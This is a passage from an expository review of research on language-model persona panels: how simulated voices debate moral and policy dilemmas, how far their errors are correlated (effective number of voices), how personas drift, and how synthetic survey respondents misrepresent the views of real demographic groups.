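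Groups of people also become more utilitarian when they discuss such dilemmas. An earlier experiment, cited by Keshmirian and colleagues, found that human groups pay more attention to consequences, but do not care less about moral rules or become less reluctant to act. Keshmirian and colleagues tested the same three explanations on the models, using dilemmas that varied in which choice had the best outcome and whether that choice broke a rule. Across all the models, the model groups became significantly more favourable only to actions that did the most good and broke no rule, and this result was borderline ($p = 0.045$).

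That resembles the human pattern, but individual models differed. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so had the best outcome. Groups of Llama 3.3 did too, but they also became more favourable to decisions with the worst outcomes, which suggests that discussion made them more approving in general. The researchers also checked whether the models' arguments had features that make people more utilitarian, such as a focus on harm or more abstract language, but these didn't explain the shift.

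The experiment also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that writing at length changes a model's rating even if it never reads another participant's view. The lone models answered once, whereas group members wrote about the dilemma for six rounds.

### Do the voices need to hear one another?

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had six current models, including GPT-6-sol, play Korean citizens debating policy questions, such as whether to protect the environment through tougher penalties or voluntary efforts. Each discussion had six personas, three starting on each side, who spoke once in each of three rounds. By the end, between 35% and 50% of the personas had changed sides, and most discussions had a clear majority.

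The researchers then ran the same personas in "sealed monologues," in which each persona still spoke three times but saw only its own earlier speeches. In five of the six models, the panels ended up with nearly the same split as before. Hearing the others had a small effect on individual discussions. About one extra persona in every three discussions ended up on a different side, beyond the variation between reruns. Repeating the question without any speeches changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers but left the panels close to evenly split.

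A persona can change its mind in a debate without being persuaded by anyone. Readers can't tell this from the transcripts, because the personas increasingly respond to one another as the debate goes on. Two other models rated the discussions for qualities such as justification and respect. Discussions in which no persona changed sides scored at least as well on almost every measure as those in which many did.

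The monologues provide a comparison that the ventilator debates and the groups of identical models lack. If the nurse would have moved to rule 2 after writing two speeches on her own, the legal adviser's argument may not have caused the change. The questions in this experiment were about policy, though, and personas might respond differently to one another's arguments about killing or breaking a promise.

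Instructions can also prevent most changes of position. In every model, far fewer personas changed sides when the debate included a one-line reminder of their starting position. A designer can therefore make a panel look stubborn or open-minded with a single sentence, and neither result is much evidence of how strong the arguments are.

Jang and colleagues also compared simulated debates with a real one. In 2017, South Korea surveyed a panel of citizens before and after they deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 59.3% before the final three-day session and 59.2% after it. The researchers built 498 personas from real survey records and had them debate in groups of six. Support moved by as much as 18 percentage points during the simulated debates, and in all six models a majority ended up against resuming. (The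 real session also had expert presentations and time for questions, which the simulation left out.)

### What sways a simulated voice

Other participants matter more in some settings. Wang and Koch (*Beyond Sycophancy*, 2026) asked a model for its view on moral dilemmas, such as whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm. They then showed it arguments from three other copies of itself, each assigned a position, and asked again. They varied how many of the three copies supported the model's first answer.

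The two weakest models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, lost confidence roughly in line with the number of peers who disagreed with them. The five stronger models held their position when two of the three peers disagreed. When all three disagreed, the stronger models abandoned their first answer in 41.5% of trials and the weaker ones in 91.5%. Three of the stronger models were most confident when one peer agreed and two disagreed, even more than when all three agreed.

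This resistance may be useful in a panel, since a lone objector is less likely to give in. But a good deliberator should respond to the quality of an argument, and the number of people making it is weak evidence of that. The apparent source of a view is no better as evidence, yet it also affected the models. In another experiment, Wang and Koch presented GPT-4o with a position it had not favoured. The model adopted the position 91% of the time when told it was its own earlier answer, and 17% of the time when told it came from another AI.

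The effect was much weaker in the newer models they tested, but Jang and colleagues found a strong effect in even newer models. Personas in that experiment switched sides 81% to 93% of the time when an opposing argument was labelled as the persona's own previous turn. They were less likely to switch when the same argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. One experiment presented only a position and the other a full argument, so we can't tell from them whether the problem is shrinking.

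The order in which models speak can matter as much as their arguments. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), three models without personas debated who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. In one format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time, then read each other's reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash initially disagreed on 464 disputes. Gemini changed its verdict on 412 of these and GPT-4.1 on only six. They eventually agreed on 290, almost always on GPT-4.1's original verdict.

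GPT-4.1 tended to keep a verdict once it had given one. But when the models spoke in turn, so that the second read the first's verdict before giving its own, GPT-4.1 became one of the most conforming. Its tendency to keep its verdicts therefore doesn't show that it has a firm moral outlook. A panel's designer could change the outcome by choosing whether to collect opening statements simultaneously or one after another.

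Personas also influence debates. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu and colleagues paired personas that disagreed about one of 131 relationship disputes and had them argue for up to five rounds. After each turn, the speaker rated who was to blame on a scale from 1 to 5, and the debate ended early if the two ratings converged.

Ideology and personality had the largest effects on both the personas' first judgments and their debates. Before debating, libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most. Age, gender and country had smaller effects, and social class had no clear effect on judgments or persuasion. In the debates, libertarian personas reached agreement most often, while authoritarian personas argued for longer and agreed less often. Personas described as open to experience and agreeable also tended to reach agreement. When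 a debate did reach consensus, personas low in these traits were more likely to have persuaded the other side to accept their original answer.

These patterns held for three of the four models, with Qwen3 again the exception. Liu and colleagues note parallels with research in psychology, but the patterns may not be evidence about which people are persuasive, because a model trained on many descriptions of stubborn authoritarians may simply write stubborn speeches when asked to play one.

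Reversing the speaking order did not significantly change how often the pairs agreed. This may be because each persona had given a judgment before the debate began, whereas the second speaker in the Reddit debates had not. As the debates went on, the models assigned higher probabilities to the ratings they chose, whether or not they had changed their ratings. Their appeals to emotion, authority and logic all became weaker over the same period, so the growing confidence was not a sign that the arguments were improving.

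In another test, GPT-4o's personas gave an average rating of 2.72 when they judged a dispute as outsiders, 3.30 when asked to imagine being the narrator, and 1.82 when asked to imagine being the narrator's opponent. These differences suggest that an impartial panel should exclude the parties to a dispute, though they should be included if the goal is to hear each side's case.

### Designing a panel

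Whoever sets up a simulated debate has to decide which voices see which others' answers. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library for this purpose. A designer can have the voices answer separately, pass a task along a chain in which each voice builds on earlier answers, or have two voices debate. The designer can also specify a custom network of which voices read which. For example, a company that wants several personas to revise a memo about an incident at work could show a female persona's comments to all the others before they respond, which gives her more influence. An optional moderator then summarises the answers.

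The library can take its personas from a national survey of American voters, choosing respondents so that the panel resembles the population. It can also instruct voices to favour rational argument in what they hear, or to give more weight to emotion and personal experience. In a small test, 20 people correctly matched debates to these two kinds of instruction 89% of the time.

Ashkinaze and colleagues then tested whether simulated focus groups could write proposals that appealed to a real audience. Conservatives preferred a simulated conservative group's ideas for a solar-panel company to those from a single prompt in 88% of comparisons. Liberals preferred a simulated liberal group's ideas for a charter school in 69% of comparisons, and for a homeless shelter in 66%.

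Members of the conservative group, which did best, never read one another's answers. The group also had an easier comparison, because only the single prompts in the other two tests asked the model to reason step by step. The results don't show whether discussion helped, but they do show that a group of personas can be useful without it. They also measure how well a proposal appeals to its audience, not whether it is right. The team says the system is inspired by human deliberation and is not a substitute for it.

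### Arguments for people to use

The debates are more convincing as a source of arguments. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, personas nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave over three rounds, and most gave reasons for both sides. The researchers suggest using such debates to show people arguments they might have missed, but they had no record of real citizens' reasons, so they couldn't check what the personas left out.

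A panel can also map disagreements without debate. Lee and colleagues label each dilemma with the pairs of their five moral theories that conflict over it, such as Kantian duty and care ethics. They treat these conflicts as a sign that a choice is difficult and don't use the panel to decide which answer is correct.

A program can rerun a simulated ethics committee's debate with a different member and record what changes, whereas a human committee usually considers a case once, with whichever members it has. With enough repeats, and monologues for comparison, a hospital could learn whether adding a lawyer tends to turn a simulated panel against reallocating ventilators, and which argument comes up when it does. The finding would be about the model and its personas, but it could still prompt the hospital to ask whether its own committee needs legal advice.

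The ventilator transcripts contain suggestions that the votes could not record. The nurse proposed giving each patient a trial of five to seven days, instead of 48 hours, before reassessing them. The disability-rights advocate argued that researchers had tested the survival scores only on people without disabilities, so an existing impairment could make a disabled patient's chances look worse than they were. Zohny warns that someone would need to check this claim. If it is true, it counts against all four rules, including the one that won both votes, because they all rank patients by such a score.

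## How many independent views does a simulated panel contain?

Rule 2 won both ventilator debates by four votes to two. If six doctors had considered the case separately and split the same way, a hospital could treat the result as some evidence for the rule. Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, showed how strong such evidence can be. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters, 85% with 25, and 98% with 101.

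This only works if the voters make their mistakes independently. If all 101 have read the same misleading newspaper article, they will tend to be wrong together, and the last hundred opinions add little to the first. Voices from one model have a similar problem, because they share the same training text and post-training and differ only in their persona descriptions.

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time, whichever persona it adopts. Twenty personas will disagree a little, but a majority vote among a thousand will almost certainly be wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes the general point that as samples from one model accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so it is right only on questions where that answer is right. Adding personas gives a more precise estimate of what the model tends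 to say, without making its most common answer any more likely to be true.

### The effective number of voices

To measure how far voices share their errors, researchers score each one as right or wrong on a long list of questions. Let $r$ be the average correlation between the errors of two voices. It is 0 if one voice's mistakes tell you nothing about another's, and 1 if they always go wrong together. If each voice is right with probability $p$, the share of $n$ voices that are right has variance

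$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

When $r$ is 0, this shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. When $r$ is positive, it never falls below $p(1-p)r$, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out. A panel of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent voices would have a variance of $p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voices:

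$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Twenty voices with $r = 0.5$ carry the information of $20/10.5$, or about 1.9, independent ones. As $n$ grows, the result approaches $1/r$, so at this correlation no number of voices is worth more than 2. Even at $r = 0.1$, twenty voices are worth only 6.9. (The 0.5 is just an illustration.)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes the formula from survey statistics, where it corrects for interviewing people who resemble one another, such as neighbours, so it applies equally to a panel that estimates how many nurses would object to a policy. The formula measures how precise the panel's average is. It doesn't predict how often the majority will be right, and it doesn't mean any two of the twenty voices could replace the rest.

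### Measured correlations

Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges. People also share errors, but to a lesser extent. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset.

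Other researchers have measured $r$ on other tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two replies. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops.

| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
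| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three most capable models in the table share the most errors. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency on a much larger scale. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

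These panels mostly combine different models, whereas a panel of personas usually uses only one. The closest comparison is *SynthAVE*, which found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At 0.53, twenty voices would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found no such family effect on their main dataset, but did find one on another. Telling one model to reason in different ways may not help much. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave each voter in a mathematics competition a different strategy, such as working backwards from the answer, but this did not fix the problem of shared errors.

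None of these figures comes from moral questions, which have no agreed answer key, but researchers can still measure how much the answers vary. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models the same 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, and had them rate 131 moral scenarios on a five-point scale. The effective number of points in use is $1/\sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the share of personas that choose point $c$. It ranges from 1, when every persona gives the same rating, to 5, when the ratings are evenly spread. The average was 1.2 for the narrowest model, Qwen3-4B, which gave the same rating under all 1,144 personas on 17 scenarios. It was 1.8 for the larger Qwen3-32B and 4.3 for a model trained for role-play.

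Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's ratings. Much of the spread may therefore be noise rather than the kind of disagreement that divides conservatives from progressives, even in the role-play model, which looks like the best source of varied opinions. Xiao and colleagues had no human ratings of these scenarios, so we can't tell how much of the variety in people's opinions the models lost.

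### Personas that drift

Members of a panel can also start with distinct positions and lose them as they debate. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues showed this in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), using models that are now obsolete, including GPT-3.5. They wrote life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas and staged debates about climate change, gun violence, racism and illegal immigration. A third participant had only the description "You are an American", to show the model's own leaning. After each round, every participant rated how serious the problem was.

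The third participant barely changed its position, and the partisans moved towards it. It leaned Democratic on three of the four topics, so the Republican moved the most. The partisans moved in the same direction even when the third participant was absent. Two Republicans talking to each other also became more moderate, whereas an experiment with human partisans in England found that like-minded groups became more polarised.

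The team then changed the model's leaning. They asked a Republican persona 100 political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the results, which took under ten minutes on one graphics card. When they reran the debates, all the participants, including the Democrat, had shifted towards Republican positions. The persona descriptions hadn't changed, so the shift must have come from the model. This is stronger evidence than the drift alone, although the training may also have changed how well the model could play a Democrat.

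In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with five other models and had a separate model score the speeches. Republican personas again moved towards the others, which stayed roughly where they were. But on some topics, pairs of like-minded personas became more extreme, so a pull towards the default isn't the only thing that moves a persona.

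Newer models differ a great deal in how much discussion draws their personas' opinions together. In Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte's *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), panels of ten personas, each committed to one side, discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. After each round, a six-item questionnaire placed each persona's opinion between −1 and 1. Five models also went through the same rounds without discussion, and every persona stayed on its side. With discussion, only 60% of Claude Opus 5's personas ended on the side they started on, and the standard deviation of their opinions was 0.18, compared with 0.41 without discussion. The opinions of GPT-5.6-sol's personas also drew closer together, while the personas of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed in two separate camps.

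The personas in the comparison neither wrote nor read speeches, so the comparison doesn't establish that the other personas persuaded one another. The sealed monologues that Jang and colleagues ran suggest that writing alone may cause some of the drift. Personas with a wider mix of starting positions could move even without speeches. When they only answered the questionnaire repeatedly, the opinions of Claude Opus 5's personas converged and those of GPT-4.1's personas spread further apart.

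Drift can also lead towards the truth. In *To Manipulate or Not* (2026), GPT-6 Luna with no assigned position almost fully endorsed the view that humans cause climate change. When it was told to argue that the causes are natural, or to be neutral, it generally moved towards that view during the debate. This does no harm if the panel's purpose is to get the facts right, but a committee that wants to know how climate sceptics would respond to a proposal no longer gets a sceptic's view.

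### Debate compared with voting

Convergence would be worth having if discussion led the voices to better answers, but *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that it does. Each voice's belief can be pictured as an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. The voice draws a ball to decide what to say, so it is right 60% of the time. After each round, it adds a ball for every answer given, including its own. Five such voices give three right answers and two wrong ones on average, so the expected contents go from 3 and 2 to 6 and 4, which is still 60%. This kind of process is called a martingale: a particular debate may raise or lower belief in the right answer, but the expected belief stays the same.

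The voices in this model, though, count answers and ignore reasons, which are what a debate is supposed to contribute. So the proof shows that debate does not help on average if good arguments are no more persuasive than bad ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this result with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which discussion can improve on the first vote under certain conditions. Experiments are needed to determine which theory better describes how language models behave.

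Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions with known answers. A single copy averaged 72%, a vote without debate 77%, and the best form of debate 74%. When they gave the copies personas on two of the sets, voting was still clearly more accurate than debate on mathematics. On medical questions, a panel that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 82% by voting before debating and 84% afterward, so debate between suitable personas may sometimes help.

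A fair test should also give both methods the same number of answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, did this with 23 small models, comparing a three-round debate among three voices with a vote among nine separate answers. Across four sets of questions, debate averaged 84.4%, the vote 84.8% and a single answer 80.4%. Debate required processing 3.4 times as much text, and nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange.

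Adding personas lowered the debate score to 81.9%. The team chose eccentric personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and measured how different they were from one another. Panels of near-identical personas did worst, but making the personas more distinct had no effect on how often their first answers differed. The questions covered arithmetic, school subjects and common sense, where a persona should have little effect on the answer, so the result may not carry over to ethics. It does show that a panel of very different personas can disagree no more than a panel of similar ones.

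### Range without independence

For a committee that only wants arguments, the range of a panel's arguments matters more than its members' independence. The committee can use an objection that only one of twenty simulated members raises, even if the other nineteen all miss it for the same reason.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how many correct answers a majority vote can discard. Fifteen models took a multiple-choice test. The best model got 90.5% of the questions right and a majority vote got 84.3%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Luck explains some of the 98.4%, since fifteen guesses at a multiple-choice question will often include the right one. Someone also has to recognise the right answer when only one model gives it. A committee can at least examine the reasons for that answer, which a vote count leaves out.

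A larger panel also won't produce an argument that the model never makes under any persona, and debate may narrow the range of arguments further. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had models write argumentative essays, ran each method 15 times per topic, and scored the variety from 1 (all the same) to 15 (all different). Qwen3-8B scored 1.52 writing alone and 1.47 after a debate among identical copies. Giving the copies different professional personas raised the score to 1.67. It rose to 2.24 when each copy had a different style of thinking, such as analytical or emotional, and read only the two answers least like its own. Essays on one topic will always resemble each other, so the differences between methods matter more than the low scores.

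Giving the simulated panelists longer biographies probably won't add independent views. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that adding attributes to personas made the voices more alike.

Mixing models adds more independent views than varying personas does. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own. So weaker models can be worth including when a committee is looking for objections, even if they add little to a vote. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) similarly finds that mixing models improves debates more than personas do.

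Even so, a mixture of models is no substitute for a mixture of people. In an experiment cited by Kim, Garg and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, pooling ten models also did little to close the gap between models and people on the Reddit dilemmas.

Data from real people can correct some of these faults. *DEBATE* (2025) compared simulated discussions with human ones. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among voices simulated by Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning the model on human discussions reduced its drop to 0.06, slightly less than among people. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that personas based on people's values improved the match with real surveys,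 but most of the gain came from the first few personas, and the answers remained less varied than people's.

The extra information in such a panel comes from the people behind the data, and simulating more voices doesn't add to it. If a hospital interviews 30 nurses and builds 500 voices from the transcripts, the panel has evidence from only 30 nurses. A committee that wants to know what nurses think would learn more from interviewing ten more nurses than from simulating a thousand more voices.

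## Where do simulated voices misrepresent real groups?

A hypothetical hospital has equal numbers of nurses and doctors. It asks them all whether staff may take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, and also uses a language model to simulate their answers. The table gives invented figures for the share who say yes.

| | Nurses | Doctors | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 55% | 45% | 50% |
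| Simulated answers | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The simulation matches the total exactly but is badly wrong about both groups. An ethics committee that checked only the last column would trust the simulation, and might then try to reconcile two professions that hardly disagree.

### Four kinds of error

The simulation gets each group's average wrong by 35 percentage points and widens the gap between the professions from 10 points to 80. It also loses most of the disagreement among nurses, since almost half of the real nurses object but only one in ten simulated nurses does. Researchers call this last error flattening, which means showing a group's members as more alike than they are.

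On a yes-or-no question these errors tend to occur together, because a group average close to 0% or 100% leaves few dissenters. On a longer scale, a model can make one error without the other. If half of a group answers 3 out of 7 and the other half answers 5, a model that always answers 4 has the right average but shows no disagreement.

A statistic called eta squared measures how much a group label tells you about a person's answer:

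$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between the group averages}}{\text{total variation in the answers}}.$$

The share of variation that a label explains is 0 when every group has the same average and 1 when the label determines the answer. In the invented hospital, profession explains $0.05^2/0.25$, or 1%, of the variation in the real answers and $0.4^2/0.25$, or 64%, of the variation in the simulated ones.

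A simulated voice can also vote as its group does but talk the way outsiders imagine the group talks. For instance, a simulated nurse might keep returning to compassion when most real nurses would bring up staffing. This error doesn't show up in vote percentages, so someone has to compare the model's words with what real nurses say and with what other people say when they pretend to be nurses.

### Right totals, wrong groups

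*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024) gave an early warning. ChatGPT's synthetic respondents came close to the averages of a real survey, but their answers varied too little, and the links between people's characteristics and their opinions were often wrong. The same prompt also gave significantly different results over a three-month period. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) remark in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that later researchers have generally cited this work as an example of how well models reproduce aggregate results.

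Shor and colleagues had 18 models predict how individual Americans had answered policy questions in a large election survey. The models relied heavily on each person's party and seemed to make much less use of the other facts in the profile. They did considerably worse on less common kinds of people, such as Black Republicans. This is expected if a model goes mainly by party, because it will answer for a Black Republican much as it would for any other Republican. Listing the same facts in a different order could also move the estimated public support for a policy by ten points or more.

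Verasight, which has published several tests of synthetic polling, sells surveys of real people and so stands to gain if synthetic polling fails. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes results in which models missed the real figures for approval of Donald Trump and voting intention by between 4 and 23 points. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, but it reached 15 for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump. The best model almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did.

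Verasight later tried to build the strongest synthetic poll it could, described in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* The poll captured the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions. Its errors were still systematic and large enough to matter on almost everything else, and when the firm broke the results down by group. Verasight concludes that digital twins predict public opinion rather than measure it.

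The firm's most recent test compared synthetic polls with an outside standard, the results of 14 Senate races in November 2026. According to *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the synthetic polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, using an average that gives extra weight to large misses. Averages of real polls from the same day missed by 6.4. The synthetic polls did reasonably well given that they interviewed no one. But an election result is a total, so a synthetic poll could predict it well while misrepresenting most of the groups that voted.

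The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, gave its models much more information. It built digital twins of its survey panel members by giving a language model each member's demographic profile and earlier answers, then asking it to complete new questionnaires as that person (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026, *Necessary for What?*). In *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys*, Smith and colleagues at Pew (2026) conclude that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with errors that were especially serious for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

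The Pew team reports in the chapter *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* that the twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, which leaves little room for dissent within any group. Each twin was given a real person's earlier answers, so thin persona descriptions can't fully explain these errors. Pew Research Center has a stake in the question because it interviews only real people and has both ethical and scientific objections to replacing them.

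In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) had three leading models answer questions from ten high-quality surveys of Americans and Canadians, covering health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The models answered as personas defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Ratto then compared them with a rule that gives every group the survey's average answer. This sounds like a very easy test, because the rule ignores differences between groups.

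The models did worse than this rule. In the invented hospital, the rule would give both professions 50% and be wrong by 5 points for each, whereas the simulation is wrong by 35. A model can lose to the rule, though, by misestimating either the differences between groups or the overall average, which the rule takes from the survey itself. Ratto found that the first problem was common, since the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

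Accuracy was lower across all the questions for disadvantaged groups: people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities. These are often the people a committee would most like to hear from, because they are less likely to be at its meetings.

### Do models exaggerate differences or shrink them?

Pew found that its twins exaggerated the differences between groups. More detailed experiments disagree about whether models usually exaggerate these differences or shrink them.

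Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic profiles of real survey participants and asked them to answer as those people. The questions came from the General Social Survey of Americans and the World Values Survey, with participants from 63 countries in the latter. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' real attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the real variation and up to 67% of the simulated variation, close to the jump from 1% to 64% for the invented hospital.

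Eta squared can rise even when the groups haven't moved apart. Suppose two equally sized groups average 3.2 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, and the standard deviation within each is 1. Eta squared, the share of the variation explained by the group label, is then about 4%. If a model reproduces both averages exactly but flattens the groups, cutting the standard deviation within each to 0.2, eta squared rises to 50%.

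Chen and colleagues therefore also compared the share of each group that answered near the high end of the scale. The models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. A campaign that used the simulation to find the group most in favour of something would have picked the wrong group at least half the time. On the international questions, up to 41% of the comparisons had a gap of at least 25 points in the simulation but at most 10 points among real people. More capable models exaggerated the gaps at least as much as the smallest one.

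The same models did well on totals, particularly when Chen and colleagues asked them to state percentages. On the American questions, their estimates differed from the real distributions by only 0.011 to 0.023 on a scale where 0 means identical, so a researcher who checked only the totals would have had good reason to be satisfied.

Wang, Shan and Ku found the opposite error, with models understating the differences between groups. They used 63 questions about economic inequality, answered by 1,000 members of Pew's panel, and 27 questions about national identity from another survey of 1,513 Americans. They gave eleven openly available models 15 demographic facts about each person and eight of that person's other answers, and had the models predict the rest. Across all pairs of groups that actually differed by at least 5 points, the typical model's simulated difference was about a fifth of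 the real one.

Black participants, for example, were 20 points less likely than White participants to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a priority for the federal government. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, even though the prompt stated each person's race. The inputs contained enough information to do better, since an ordinary statistical model given the same inputs produced a gap of 17 points. Overall, the statistical model recovered 74% of the size of real differences on one survey and 55% on the other. But it had learned from other participants' answers to the same question, and those don't exist when the question is new.

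Part of the contradiction may come from how researchers collect the answers. At temperature zero, a model always gives its most likely answer. If 55% of nurses and 45% of doctors say yes, a model that leans slightly the same way will answer yes for every nurse and no for every doctor. Wang, Shan and Ku avoided this by using the probability the model assigned to each answer. The collection method can't be the only reason, because Chen and colleagues found exaggeration even when models gave whole distributions of answers.

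The two teams also looked at different gaps between groups. Chen and colleagues included questions on which the real groups hardly differ, so any gap the model created would count as exaggeration. The main results in *Necessary for What?* cover only gaps that exist. A model that shrinks most real gaps but creates others could therefore appear to exaggerate differences in Chen and colleagues' experiment and understate them in the other.

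Ratto's results also show the three models compressing differences between groups on some topics and exaggerating them on others. For example, the models erased differences in reported access to services but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on some other questions. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different directions on the same question. A simple correction, such as halving every simulated gap, therefore wouldn't work, because the person applying it would need to know in advance which gaps were too large.

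### Answering for the label

In the ventilator debates, the nurse's file contained much more than her profession, and a digital twin is given even more information. Wang, Shan and Ku swapped the labels to test whether the voice depends on all this material, with the word "nurse" or "Republican" as just one detail.

Each model received one person's eight earlier answers and the demographic profile of someone else chosen at random. Most of the simulated differences between groups followed the assigned profile rather than the person's real demographics. The typical model reproduced 36% of the real differences between groups in the Pew panel when the simulated answers were grouped by assigned profile, but only 12% when they were grouped by the real demographics of the people who had given the earlier answers.

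For example, real people with household incomes of at least \$100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning between \$30,000 and \$50,000 to own shares, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. After the swap, the typical model's simulated answers differed by 51 points between people whose prompts listed these two incomes, and by 2 points between people who actually had them.

The statistical model also followed the swapped labels, so part of this effect comes from treating a predictor's inputs as accurate. But it made more use of people's own answers and still reproduced 27% of the differences between their actual groups.

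This weakens a common check on simulated voices, which is whether simulated Republicans answer like Republicans and simulated graduates like graduates. A model can pass much of that check by responding to the label while learning little from the person it is supposed to imitate. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one demographic fact at a time and found something similar. The models' answers changed with every field in the profile, including fields for which there was no evidence of an effect on people's answers.

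How much this matters depends on the question. Wang, Shan and Ku divided the Pew questions into those about circumstances, such as savings and debts, and those about attitudes, such as what causes inequality. The typical model reproduced 76% of the group differences in circumstances but only 22% of those in attitudes. The statistical model reproduced 92% and 77%, so attitudes were more predictable than the typical model's results would suggest. A label such as "high income" predicts whether someone owns shares much better than it predicts what they think society owes the poor. (Labels don't always suffice for circumstances either, as Ratto's results on access to services suggest.) Moral questions are about attitudes, where the models were weaker.

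Religion and ethnic origin gave the worst results. The typical model's gap between religious groups was 63% as large as the real one for their circumstances, but 0% as large for their attitudes. Models also reversed some differences. Roman Catholics in the survey were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring an adequate income in retirement. When the prompt included religion, seven of the eleven models had atheists saying this more often. People of Mexican origin cared more than people of English origin about American ancestry as part of being truly American, but six models had them caring less.

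Better models reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. Within each model family, the larger version reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the differences in the Pew panel. The best models in the experiment, which also included GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, reproduced about 60% of them, compared with 82% for the statistical model. Average accuracy was also a poor guide to accuracy about groups. Adding the profile made Llama 3.1 8B's estimates of group differences more accurate overall, but it also made the model reverse the direction of 104 more differences.

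### How much of the person is in a digital twin?

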